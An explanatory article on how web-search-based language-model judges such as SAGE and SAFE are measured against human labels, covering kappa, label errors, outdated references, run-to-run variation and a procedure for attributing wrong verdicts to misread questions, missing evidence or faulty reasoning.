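# How language-model judges that use web search go wrong: misread questions, missing evidence and faulty reasoning

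## How a judge that searches the web checks an answer

A language-model judge is a language model that grades output, usually from another model. Developers use such judges because human graders are slow and expensive. When a question has a definite answer, the judge reads the question and a candidate answer (the answer being graded) and returns a verdict of right or wrong. The task is easiest when the dataset includes a reference answer, meaning an answer stored as correct, because the judge then only has to decide whether the two answers agree.

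A search-based judge retrieves evidence, typically from the web, and then rules the candidate answer right or wrong. It doesn't need a reference answer, which is useful because often there isn't one. Someone has to write a reference answer, it goes out of date, and it may leave out other answers that are just as good.

### Why a judge needs evidence

A judge with no reference answer and no search tool can use only the text it is given and what it remembers from training. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where the verdict ŷ depends on the material under evaluation, x, and the supplied context, C. If the deciding fact is in neither x nor C, the judge has to remember it. For instance, a claimed drug dosage may need checking against current prescribing information, but a model's memory stops at its training date.

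Many judges also tend to believe what they read, which leads to false acceptances, where a judge marks a wrong answer as right. In *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), GPT-3.5 graded its own answers to a set of trivia-like questions without any help and passed 86% of them, while a GPT-4 grader with the reference answers passed 50%. In another case from the paper, judges without search accepted an answer that named Erica Campbell as the singer of the theme song for the television show *Half & Half*. A search turns up the actual singer, Melonie Daniels.

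In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency to accept in a different task, where 14 models judged feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but identified less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

Not every judge errs mainly in this direction. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 about 4,530 answers to numerical questions about perovskite solar cells, with no reference answers and no retrieved text. It accepted 11.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of the right ones. The much smaller Qwen3-8B accepted 58.0% of the wrong ones. So a strong judge that cannot check an answer may have a higher rate of false rejection (ruling a right answer wrong) than of false acceptance. Opus still made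 more false acceptances than false rejections, because about four in five of the answers were wrong. In both kinds of error, the judge lacks the fact it needs, and it may still be confident. *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 paper on detecting invented claims, found that three judges without reference evidence had high average confidence but low agreement with the labels.

### SAGE, step by step

SAGE (Search-AuGmented Evaluation) is a search-based judge for short answers. Badshah and colleagues presented it at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. A single language model does all the reading and writing, with different instructions at each step.

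1. Query. The model reads the question and writes a web search query. It does not see the candidate answer yet, so the first search does not presume that the answer is correct. The instructions tell it to pick out names and dates and to consider whether the question is ambiguous.
2. Search. A search service returns up to three snippets, each with a title, a short piece of text and a link. SAGE works from the snippets and does not go on to read the pages behind them.
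3. Summary. The model condenses the snippets into a few neutral sentences, mentioning any conflict between them.
4. Reflection. Now the candidate answer comes in. The model compares it with the summary and notes whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or leaves the matter open, and what is still missing. It may not give a verdict at this point.
5. Refined query. Using the question, the last query, the summaries so far and the latest reflection, the model writes a more specific query, and the next round begins.

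Each round i adds a triple (qᵢ, Eᵢ, rᵢ) of query, evidence summary and reflection to a running memory M. After three rounds the model produces a verdict v and a written rationale ρ:

(v, ρ) = J(x, ŷ, M₃)

Here x is the question and ŷ is the candidate answer (the survey uses ŷ for the verdict). The evidence packet is the material the judge reads before ruling. In SAGE, it contains summaries and reflections but not the original snippets. If a summary omits a date needed to check the answer, the judge will not see that date unless a later search finds it again.

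SAGE runs three rounds for every answer, even if the first search settles the question or the third leaves it open. Each round takes one search and three model calls (query, summary, reflection), and the verdict takes one more call, for a total of three searches and ten calls. Badshah and colleagues measured about 26 seconds per answer, compared with under two seconds for a judge without search, and put the cost at roughly $0.0043 per answer.

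### A run that ends correctly

One published example uses the question "When was the last perfect game thrown in baseball?" In a perfect game, no opposing batter reaches base, and there have been only two dozen in American major league history. The candidate answer was Félix Hernández of the Seattle Mariners, on August 15, 2012.

SAGE first searched for "last perfect game in MLB history" (MLB is Major League Baseball). According to the summary of the results, Domingo Germán of the New York Yankees pitched a perfect game against the Oakland Athletics on June 28, 2023. In its reflection, the model compared the two dates and identified the candidate answer as out of date. It then refined its query to "perfect game baseball MLB after 2012" to target the discrepancy between the answer and the evidence. SAGE judged the answer wrong and cited Germán's game in its rationale.

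Search is good at catching this kind of error. Hernández's game was once the right answer, and a judge whose knowledge was equally out of date would probably have accepted it. One search exposed the problem, and the judge used the refined query as a check.

In the first step, however, the judge's query narrowed the question from baseball to Major League Baseball. The change is harmless for this candidate answer, which mentions the major leagues and is wrong on either reading, but it would matter for others. On September 7, 2026, Thomas Pannone threw a nine-inning perfect game for the Nashville Sounds, a minor-league team, as 95.3 The Score reported in *Thomas Pannone authors International League's fifth 9-inning perfect game* (2026). Someone who now answers "June 28, 2023" is right about the major leagues but wrong about baseball as a whole, and a judge that searches only for "MLB" is unlikely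 to notice that the question has two readings.

### One search, or a search for every claim

The simplest alternative is to search once. In the single-search baseline that Badshah and colleagues built, the judge sends one query, reads the top three snippets and gives its verdict without summarizing, reflecting or searching again. This takes about three seconds, but the verdict depends on what those three snippets contain.

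Long answers need another approach, since a biography of several hundred words can be right about the birthplace and wrong about the prizes. The best-known method is SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. A model first splits the response into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. It rewrites each fact to make sense alone, for example by naming the film in "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford." It then discards facts that it considers irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, it writes a Google query and reads the results, doing this five times by default, and then decides whether the results support the fact.

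The output is a verdict on each fact, which is more informative than one verdict on the whole response but much slower to produce. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE took over 28 minutes and cost about $0.49 per response when its steps ran one after another. On 786 facts from biographies, SAFE's verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 84.48% of the time.

Their own method, which checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for the facts that Wikipedia does not support, reached 89.31%. They saw many duplicate results among SAFE's five searches and suspected that the surplus text distracted the model. Extra searches are useful when they return new information, which SAGE's reflection step is meant to ensure.

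### Measuring agreement with people

Comparing a judge's verdicts with people's shows how good the judge is. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), for example, a model judge and human raters graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. Each cell gives its share of all answers.

| | Humans: right | Humans: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: right | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
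| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge ruled right, which is 0.9 out of 28.0, or 3.2%. The false rejection rate is the share of right answers that it ruled wrong, which is 10.8 out of 72.0, or 15.0%. Neither rate is a share of all answers. This judge is much more likely to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one.

Judge and humans agreed on 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3% of the answers. Some of that agreement would have come about by luck, because two raters who both say "right" most of the time will often coincide. Cohen's kappa removes the part that luck would explain:

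κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, here 0.883. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned verdicts at random but kept its overall proportions of "right" and "wrong". The raters would then agree on "right" with probability 0.621 × 0.720 and on "wrong" with probability 0.379 × 0.280, so Pₑ is 0.553. Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

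The correction matters most when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. In the solar-cell study by Han and colleagues, 79.6% of the answers were wrong, so a judge that rejected every answer without reading it would have agreed with the truth 79.6% of the time but had a kappa of zero. Claude Opus 5.5 without references agreed 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.557.

Kappa, however, also depends on the share of answers that are right. If the legal judge kept the same two error rates but 95% of the answers were right, its kappa would fall from 0.74 to about 0.35, although it would be no worse at telling a right answer from a wrong one. Kappas from datasets with very different shares of right answers are therefore hard to compare, and the two error rates should be reported alongside them.

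### What the searches buy

Badshah and colleagues compared SAGE with human graders on two datasets, using 300 questions from each. AmbigQA contains questions with more than one valid answer because their wording is ambiguous. HotpotQA contains questions that require facts from several sources. Three graduate researchers graded every candidate answer against the reference answer, and the study treated their majority vote as correct.

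In the comparison below, one model both wrote the candidate answers and judged them. The paper calls it "GPT-4o", but it is GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. The figures are Cohen's kappa, measuring agreement with the human majority.

| Judge | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| No search, majority of ten verdicts from the same model | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| No search, majority of three different models | 0.61 | 0.53 |
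| One search, snippets straight to the judge | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One full SAGE round | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three SAGE rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A single search produces much of the gain on both datasets. Summarizing the same number of snippets and reflecting on them adds a little more. The two further rounds add 0.17 on AmbigQA but only 0.06 on HotpotQA. More rounds do not always help. Results dipped slightly at two rounds, when refined queries sometimes went off topic, and declined again at four, as redundant material accumulated. Voting among three models without any search came within 0.04 of the single search on AmbigQA.

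With about half of the HotpotQA answers right, a kappa of 0.70 means agreement on roughly 85% of answers, so about one verdict in seven is wrong. For AmbigQA, the error rate is closer to one in twenty-five.

The three-round figures are also close to the best in the paper. Badshah and colleagues tried three models as judges on answers from each of the three, and with SAGE the nine kappas ranged from 0.57 to 0.91 on AmbigQA and from 0.41 to 0.70 on HotpotQA. Search raised kappa in all nine pairings, so it does seem to help these older models judge answers, but how much it helps is less certain. When the researchers replaced the search service Serper with its competitor Tavily, kappa after three rounds on AmbigQA was 0.70 instead of 0.91, a larger drop than they got from cutting three rounds to one.

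Evidence also doesn't help with every kind of question. Han and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 up to eight passages per answer that the answering system had retrieved, and its kappa rose only from 0.557 to 0.576. The judge could not run its own searches, so this is not a test of SAGE's loop. But many of the questions asked for things like the median of a measurement across a large body of papers, which a handful of passages doesn't contain, whereas one good snippet can settle a trivia question.

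### Where a wrong verdict can start

When a verdict is wrong, we can look for the error in each step of the procedure. Badshah and colleagues read 100 cases in which SAGE and the human majority disagreed, and attributed 23 to misread questions, 15 to missing evidence and 32 to faulty reasoning.

Contextual misunderstanding is an error that starts when the judge misreads the question. This can happen in the first search query, as it nearly does when "baseball" becomes "MLB", and every later query may then repeat the mistake. It can also happen during the reflection or the verdict, when the judge checks the candidate answer against a different question from the one asked.

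Evidence is incomplete when the judge doesn't have enough information to determine whether the answer is right. The problem usually starts with the search, which returns three snippets that may all lack the needed fact. The summary can also omit a fact the search found, and the fixed limit of three rounds can end the search too soon.

A judge makes a reasoning error when it understands the question and has enough evidence but still reaches the wrong verdict. The error can occur during the reflection, when the model first weighs the evidence against the answer, or in the verdict itself. A judge can make this error even when it gathered the evidence itself. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges inspected the same database migration and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The judge that had also read a false note from an earlier screening, attributed to an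 expert, still marked the run as failed.

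## Establishing which verdicts are wrong

Badshah and colleagues sorted 100 SAGE verdicts by cause. All of them disagreed with the human majority, but they were not necessarily all wrong. In one published example, the question was "Which 'Roseanne' star is in Scream 2?" and the candidate answer was Sarah Michelle Gellar. SAGE's searches showed that Gellar was in the film but had no connection to *Roseanne*, and that Laurie Metcalf was in both. SAGE ruled the answer wrong. The paper lists this as a false rejection, although the evidence printed with the example supports SAGE's verdict.

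Another example is harder to settle. The question was "Who made communication by wireless telegraphy for the first time?" and the candidate answer was Guglielmo Marconi. SAGE's evidence credited Marconi with the first practical system, but it also mentioned an 1895 experiment by Jagadish Chandra Bose and reports of wireless telegraphy on ships in 1891. SAGE ruled the answer wrong, and the paper classifies the verdict as a reasoning error. The question doesn't specify whether an early demonstration counts as communication, so a careful person could agree with either the judge or the label.

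When a judge disagrees with a label, the judge, the human rater or the reference answer may be wrong, or the question may have more than one right answer. An auditor has to establish which of these applies before looking for the cause of an error.

### How people labelled SAGE's test answers

The three graduate researchers who worked for Badshah and colleagues graded 1,800 answers, 300 from each of three models on each of the two datasets. They saw each question with its reference answer and the candidate answer, in random order and without the model's name, and marked the candidate answer true or false. Their instructions were to accept paraphrases, to reject answers that left out something essential, and to accept an answer that matched any one of several references. They could look facts up, but the reference answer remained the main standard. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed.

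Their agreement was almost perfect, ranging from 97.0% to 98.3% across the six sets of 300 answers. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from 0.95 to 0.98. But these figures mostly measure how consistently three people can compare an answer with a reference. If the reference is wrong, all three are likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement will still be high.

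Raters agree less when they have to find the evidence themselves than when they are given a reference answer. The three annotators who checked biographical facts for Zhao and colleagues could use the whole internet but had no reference answers, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.77. The tasks also differ, so the reference answers may not explain the whole gap.

A second round of labelling can have the same weakness as a shared reference. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators recorded the web address and passage behind each judgment, which makes their work easy to check. Two more people received the same passages and relabelled 50 of the claims. All the labels agreed for 94% of these claims. This tested whether people read a passage the same way, but it couldn't reveal a better source that contradicted the passage.

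The choice of standard can also change a judge's apparent error rate several times over. When GPT-4o-mini used SAGE to judge its own AmbigQA answers, it disagreed with the human majority on about 4% of them. It disagreed on 17% with a GPT-4 grader that had the reference answers. That grader, which Badshah and colleagues describe as a proxy for human labels, is the only standard for three of the paper's five datasets.

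### Disagreements in which the judge was right

The best-known check of this kind tested SAFE, a method that splits a long response into facts and searches for each one. Jerry Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's verdicts with crowdworkers' labels on about 16,000 facts and found 72% agreement. They then re-examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76 and the crowdworkers in 19.

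The crowdworkers could use only preset Wikipedia pages, whereas SAFE could search Google. A rater confined to an actor's page will mark a fact about a film as unsupported if that page omits it, even if the fact is easy to find elsewhere. *Verify with Caution* (2025) cites earlier work that found such unequal access to be a major source of apparent errors by automatic checkers. Zhao and colleagues let their raters search freely, and SAFE's agreement with them was higher, at about 84%.

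SAFE does make errors of its own. Zhao and colleagues attribute these errors to the duplicate search results and to Google's snippets, which often lack context and can mislead the model. They also cite earlier findings that SAFE's relevance filter discards facts it should have kept for checking.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 14 datasets. They collected 1,749 statements, each paired with a document and a label for whether the document supports it. Four language models checked every statement against its document, without searching, and at least one disagreed with the label for 40% of the statements. Other model judges then screened the explanations for the disputed verdicts for completeness, logic and faithfulness, which left 344 cases for people to inspect.

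Two annotators judged whether the model's reasoning in each case was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable. If both found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, the label was wrong. If both found the reasoning incorrect and nothing debatable, the model was wrong. Every other case counted as ambiguous.

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% |
| Label wrong | 117 | 34% |
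| Model wrong | 68 | 20% |

Only one in five of these disagreements was a clear model error. The share would be higher among all disagreements, because the screening had already removed about half of them, including those with the weakest explanations.

Many of the ambiguous cases involved small details. The most common problem was an incomplete or indirect document, such as one that omits a person's full name when the statement gives it. Other cases depended on rounding, or on background knowledge such as the fact that "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same football club. Even after an initial filter removed statements that nobody could verify, the two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of cases in the first round.

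Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the models' ranking. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, dropped from second to fifth out of nine, while OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second.

When a judge finds new evidence and disagrees with a label, the label may still be right. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a judge 34 claims from the FEVER dataset with the label "not enough information". The judge matched 24 of the labels with a small store of selected passages, but only 6 with all of Wikipedia, nearly always because it now ruled the claim supported or refuted. It may have found evidence that the annotators had missed, or it may have read too much into loosely related pages. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check which, so they don't count these cases as labelling errors.

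### How often experts miss an error

Even specialists make many mistakes on difficult material, which limits how much better raters can help. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level experts to check claims from long research reports written by AI systems. Each had published in the field, had proposed the research questions and could choose the three reports they felt most confident about. They received full payment only if they passed hidden tests.

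The tests were 143 claims with known answers, scattered among the others. The researchers had altered 120 of them to contain a realistic error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualifier. The experts were right on 60.8% of the 143, although they reported high confidence. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The experts must have accepted at least 33 of the false claims, even if they wrongly rejected all 23 sound ones.

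This error rate isn't typical of human labels, since the set contained far more false claims than an ordinary report would, and a single claim could take hours to check, whereas most trivia answers take minutes. But it shows that even motivated experts can mislabel claims.

The experts did much better as reviewers. In later rounds they saw an AI agent's verdict and evidence whenever it disagreed with the current label, and decided whether to change the label. After three rounds with increasingly capable agents, their accuracy was 90.9%. A breakdown of one round shows how people responded to the agent:

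| Before the review | Share of test claims | Expert right after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 44.8% | all |
| Expert wrong, agent right | 28.0% | 80% |
| Expert right, agent wrong | 16.1% | 83% |
| Both wrong | 11.2% | none |

Seeing the agent's argument helped the expert more often than it hurt, but the expert accepted the agent's verdict in about one in six of the cases where the expert had been right and the agent wrong. The last row matters most for an audit. When the expert and the agent were both wrong, there was usually no dispute to review, and none of those errors were found.

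Reviewing only the cases where the judge and the label disagree biases the estimate in the judge's favour. Each corrected label can only raise the judge's score, and errors that the judge and the label share go unexamined. Huang and colleagues re-examined the disagreements between their own checker and two older datasets, and the checker's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on one and from 82.0% to 93.0% on the other. Much of the gain may be real, but this method could not have lowered the score.

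### Reference answers that are outdated, incomplete or too literal

A reference answer can be correct when written and wrong a year later. Badshah and colleagues give the example "Where is EMNLP this year?" from FreshQA, a dataset of questions about recent events. EMNLP, an annual conference on language processing, was in Miami in 2024 and Suzhou in 2025. The researchers used the December 2024 version of FreshQA, for which the correct reference answer would have been Miami, but ran their searches in 2025, when SAGE correctly found Suzhou.

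An outdated reference can make a judge's correct verdicts count as errors. Correctly rejecting "Miami" is scored as a false rejection, and correctly accepting "Suzhou" is scored as a false acceptance. This problem especially affects judges that search the web, because they can find a current answer that the dataset lacks.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured how common outdated reference answers are. They selected questions whose answers change over time from five datasets and compared the reference answers with what a search pipeline found in July 2025. The share of outdated answers was 24% in Natural Questions, 37% in TriviaQA and 64% in BoolQ. On the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, 24% of GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the current fact but not the reference answer, so they would have been marked wrong.

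These shares cover only the time-sensitive questions in each dataset. Human reviewers also found that the search pipeline had retrieved the right answer in only about 90% of the cases they checked. Still, SAGE's test datasets include Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and AmbigQA takes its questions from Natural Questions.

A reference can also be incomplete. SAGE's raters accepted an answer that matched any listed reference, which works as long as the list covers every valid reading of the question. In the perfect-game example, raters using a list restricted to the major leagues would reject Pannone's minor-league game.

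The rule for comparing answers can also be at fault. Exact match, a traditional rule, accepts an answer only if its text matches a reference after minor tidying. "The Burj Khalifa in Dubai" fails if the reference is "Burj Khalifa". On AmbigQA, exact match passed 50% of GPT-3.5's answers, while the GPT-4 grader passed 67% with the same references. Exact match also agreed less with the human raters, with kappas of 0.48 to 0.60 compared with 0.70 to 0.90 for the GPT-4 grader. An auditor who uses exact match as the standard will count many of a judge's correct acceptances as wrong.

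### Verdicts that change on a second run

Even with perfect labels, one run doesn't fully describe a judge, because the same request can receive a different verdict the next time. Pavlíček and colleagues measured this with Qwen 3.5, a model with 9 billion parameters, on 293 factual claims. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model should always choose the most likely next word, and fixed the random seed. In the second run, the judge received the same requests, including the evidence, and gave a different verdict on 20 of them.

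Of those 20 changes, 11 affected whether the verdict was correct. The other nine replaced one wrong verdict with another, which is possible because the judge had more than two verdicts to choose from. The number of correct verdicts changed by only one on each of the three datasets, because the improvements and the new errors nearly cancelled out.

When the judge worked from full source collections instead of small sets of passages, even more verdicts changed between the two runs, 32 in all.

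| Dataset | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| FEVER 2.0 | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| AVeriTeC | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| All | 11 | 10 | +1 |

If *a* verdicts go from wrong to right and *b* go from right to wrong, the score changes by *a* − *b*, although *a* + *b* verdicts changed in correctness. Here 21 verdicts changed in correctness, but the score moved by only one claim out of 293.

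The amount of variation differs between pairs of runs. Two consecutive runs on another 714 claims gave identical replies. Two runs on the original 293 claims, one in reverse order, also matched each other, but 32 of their verdicts differed from those of an earlier run. Pavlíček and colleagues suspect that the server's reuse of stored computations plays a part, but they didn't isolate the cause. Two runs in quick succession may therefore make a judge look more stable than it is.

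Badshah and colleagues ran SAGE twice on separate days and both times got a Macro-F1 of 0.96 on AmbigQA and 0.85 on HotpotQA. (Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for how well the judge identifies right answers and one for wrong answers.) They concluded that SAGE is stable and that its later steps compensate for small changes in the search results.

The scores alone can't establish that. Macro-F1 depends on how many right and wrong answers the judge accepts and rejects, not on which ones. SAGE made about 12 errors in 300 verdicts on AmbigQA. If it made 12 in both runs, they could be the same 12, or they could all be different, in which case 24 verdicts would have changed. On HotpotQA, with about 45 errors per run, as many as 90 verdicts could have changed. The real numbers are probably much smaller, but finding them requires comparing the two runs answer by answer.

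### A labelling procedure

These problems suggest the following procedure for an audit.

1. Save the question, the candidate answer, the evidence packet, the verdict and the date of the search. Without the date, a rater can't tell whether an answer was right when the judge ruled on it.
2. Sample agreements as well as disagreements. Suppose a judge and the labels agree on 850 of 1,000 answers, and a review of the other 150 finds 60 judge errors. If a random sample of 100 agreements contains 4 in which both were wrong, there are probably about 34 more errors among the 850. The total is then 94 instead of 60. A sample this small leaves a wide margin, from about 13 to 84 additional errors.
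3. Have at least two people grade each answer without seeing the judge's verdict, the reference or each other's labels. They should search for themselves and record the source and passage they relied on.
4. Let raters choose "question has no single answer" and "cannot be determined" as well as right and wrong.
5. After the raters have committed to a label, show them the reference and the judge's evidence, but not its verdict. They can now mark the stored label as wrong or correct their own. Keep both labels, so that it is clear how often the new material changed someone's mind.
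6. Mix in some answers whose status is already known, including wrong ones that look plausible, to measure how many errors the raters miss.
7. Run the judge again on another day and compare individual verdicts. If a verdict changes on the same evidence, a single run is a poor basis for tracing its cause.

The extra choices in the fourth step can affect many labels. For *VISTA* (2025), annotators rechecked conversations from existing datasets and disagreed with the original labels in 26.4% of turns. In 86.7% of those disagreements, they labeled as unverifiable a turn that the dataset had marked as verifiable. The auditor's method of combining labels also affects the result. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* kept the labels "unclear" and "unevaluable" only if all three annotators chose them, so a claim that two of the three found unclear could still get a definite label.

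Hiding the verdict has a drawback, because the experts in the study by Huang and colleagues learned a lot from the agent. Showing the evidence in the fifth step should recover some of that benefit, though none of these studies tested this exact sequence.

The results should include separate rates for false acceptance and false rejection, with the questions that have no single answer counted apart from both. Accuracy alone can hide a large difference in how judges fail. Huang and colleagues tested SAFE on claims from research reports, along with GPT-Researcher, a report-writing agent that they adapted for checking. Both used GPT-4.1. Their accuracies were 56% and 69%, but the other published figures imply very different errors:

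| Checker | Supported claims rejected | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 59% | about 20% |
| GPT-Researcher | 1% | about 78% |

SAFE tends to reject a claim when its search finds nothing useful, while GPT-Researcher accepts sources that are only loosely related. Despite its lower accuracy, SAFE would be the better choice for someone who mainly wants to keep false claims out of a report.

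## Tracing each wrong verdict to its cause

Once an auditor knows which verdicts are wrong, they need to find out why, because different causes need different remedies. Clarifying the question won't help if the judge never found the deciding fact. If the judge had that fact but drew the wrong conclusion from it, more searching won't help either.

Badshah and colleagues sorted their 100 disagreements between SAGE and the human majority into five causes: misread questions, missing evidence, faulty reasoning, hallucination and conflicting evidence. In a hallucination, the evidence is inconclusive, so the judge falls back on what it learned in training and invents a justification. When evidence conflicts, the judge weighs the sources badly, for example by relying too much on the earlier ones.

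| Cause | Share of the 100 cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 32% | 24% to 42% |
| Contextual misunderstanding | 23% | 16% to 32% |
| Incomplete evidence | 15% | 9% to 23% |
| Hallucination | 13% | 8% to 21% |
| Conflicting evidence | 7% | 3% to 14% |

The shares add up to 90%, and the paper does not explain the other ten cases. It also gives no confidence intervals, so the ones in the table were calculated separately, using Wilson's formula for a proportion. They account for chance in which 100 cases were drawn.

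Overlapping intervals are only a rough guide to whether two causes differ, because all the shares come from one sample and each case counts only once. For two shares p₁ and p₂ of the same n cases, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n]

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. Reasoning errors lead incomplete evidence by 17 points, with an interval from 4 to 30, so the sample supports that difference. Their lead over contextual misunderstanding is 9 points, with an interval from −5 to 23. Contextual misunderstanding leads incomplete evidence by 8 points, with an interval from −4 to 20. In a larger sample, either of these last two orders could reverse. An auditor would need about 260 cases before the interval around a 9-point lead like this one excluded zero.

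Even the difference between reasoning errors and incomplete evidence depends on how the ten unexplained cases are classified. If all ten lacked evidence, the counts would be 32 and 25, and the interval for the difference would run from −8 to 22, which includes zero.

The shares also combine two datasets, and judges probably misread AmbigQA's ambiguous questions more often than HotpotQA's questions. SAGE disagrees with people more often on HotpotQA, so a random sample of disagreements will probably contain more HotpotQA questions. The shares could be very different for a judge used mostly on ambiguous questions.

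### One error, several possible causes

The intervals also don't account for uncertainty about which cause is right. Someone assigned each cause by reading the case, and another reader might have chosen a different one.

The paper illustrates hallucination with the *Roseanne* case described earlier, in which it counts SAGE's rejection of Sarah Michelle Gellar as an error. The accompanying text states that SAGE concluded Gellar was a *Roseanne* star, which is the opposite of the recorded verdict. According to the explanation printed with the record, the invented fact came from the candidate answer. If so, the model that wrote the answer hallucinated and the judge caught it, so the case should not count as one of the judge's errors.

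The categories also overlap in cases where the verdict really is wrong. The paper's example of a contextual misunderstanding is about a hospital's opening date, and its example of a reasoning error is about the first wireless telegraphy, but the explanation in both captions is that SAGE "misinterpreted the question's intent".

Hallucination, as the paper defines it, starts with inconclusive evidence, so a coder could just as well label it incomplete evidence. If all 13 hallucinations were relabeled this way, incomplete evidence would rise from 15% to 28% of the cases and overtake contextual misunderstanding. The seven cases of conflicting evidence are reasoning errors if the judge had enough information to tell which source was right, and cases of incomplete evidence if it didn't. Counting all seven as reasoning errors would put reasoning errors at 39% and incomplete evidence at 28%, while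 counting them as incomplete evidence would put the figures at 32% and 35%. The most common cause could therefore change even if coders agreed on what happened in every case.

Badshah and colleagues report how well their raters agreed on whether answers were right, but not how well they agreed on the causes of wrong verdicts. The printed examples are also hard to recheck. In one about the number of members in two bands, the first round's reflection already includes a reference to a contradiction "leading to a flawed decision", although SAGE doesn't produce a verdict until after the third round. Someone seems to have added comments to the judge's output. An auditor should keep the raw output of every step and store any comments separately.

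Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same overlap in *SearchAuditor*, which traces the causes of 1,243 failed runs by search agents, models that answer hard questions through long series of searches. Under their first, detailed list of causes, one wrong answer could fit several labels. The same error might count as settling on a candidate too early, accepting a candidate that broke one of the question's conditions, or explaining away contrary evidence. They merged the list into six causes and then reread the runs, because a case filed under an old label did not always belong under the new one. Only one person labelled each run, with suggestions from a language model, so this study doesn't measure agreement between labellers either.

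### A rule for assigning causes

Liang and colleagues label the earliest decision that caused the failure, meaning that correcting it would have made the right answer reachable. They treat later errors as symptoms. When a bad search result misled the agent, they label the search if the query was wrong, and otherwise the first decision that misused the result.

This rule suits a search-based judge because the judge's steps follow a fixed order. Before opening the record of a run, the coder writes down what the question asks and what evidence would settle it. The coder then reads the steps in order and marks the first one that failed as the cause.

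| Step | How it failed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Query | It asks about something other than the question | Contextual misunderstanding |
| Search results | The query was sound, but the results lack the deciding fact | Incomplete evidence |
| Summary | The results contain the fact, but the summary omits or garbles it | Incomplete evidence |
| Reflection or verdict | The judge tests the answer against a different question | Contextual misunderstanding |
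| Reflection or verdict | The judge has the right question and enough evidence but draws the wrong conclusion | Reasoning error |

A failure counts as the cause of a wrong verdict only if no later step repaired it. Suppose the first summary drops a date, the second search finds it again, and the judge then misreads it. The cause is a reasoning error, because the judge had the date when it gave its verdict.

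Under this rule, a hallucination counts as incomplete evidence, with a note that the judge answered from memory. The note is worth keeping because some of these errors might be prevented without improving the search. SAGE's instructions let the judge use its own knowledge when the evidence is inconclusive, so changing those instructions might be enough.

Two people should code every case independently and record the passage that shows the failure. They should calculate kappa for the causes before they discuss their differences, because agreement reached through discussion doesn't show how clear the rule is. Cases still in dispute go into their own category so that the published shares add up to 100%.

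The judge's explanation of its verdict is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can reach a verdict for reasons other than the ones it gives. It's safer to examine each step's input and output.

For now, a language model can suggest places to look, but a person should assign the cause. The best method that Liang and colleagues tested used GPT-5.5, which read each failed run without seeing the correct answer or searching the web. It chose the same cause as the human annotator in 54.8% of the runs and exactly the same step in 44.9%. It got the cause right and the step at least approximately right in 38.1%. These runs averaged 73 messages, much longer than SAGE's three rounds, so a model might do better on a short record.

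### Following the evidence to the verdict

Some of this work needs little interpretation. An auditor who knows which passage settles a question can check the saved record to see whether the judge received that passage.

Pavlíček and colleagues used this approach on their 293 factual claims. The datasets include reference evidence, meaning the sentences or answers that human annotators had used to settle each claim. The researchers followed this evidence through four stages:

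1. The store, which is the collection of text available for searching.
2. The search results, with up to 40 passages for each search.
3. The evidence packet, with at most eight passages.
4. The verdict.

A claim can have more than one sufficient set of evidence, and one complete set is enough. If 𝒜 contains all the sufficient sets for a claim and P is the reference evidence present at a given stage, then the evidence is complete when

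∃A ∈ 𝒜 such that A ⊆ P

A packet must contain every fact in at least one of the sets. The paper's example is the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. To settle it, the judge needs to know that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is in France. A packet with only two of these facts is incomplete.

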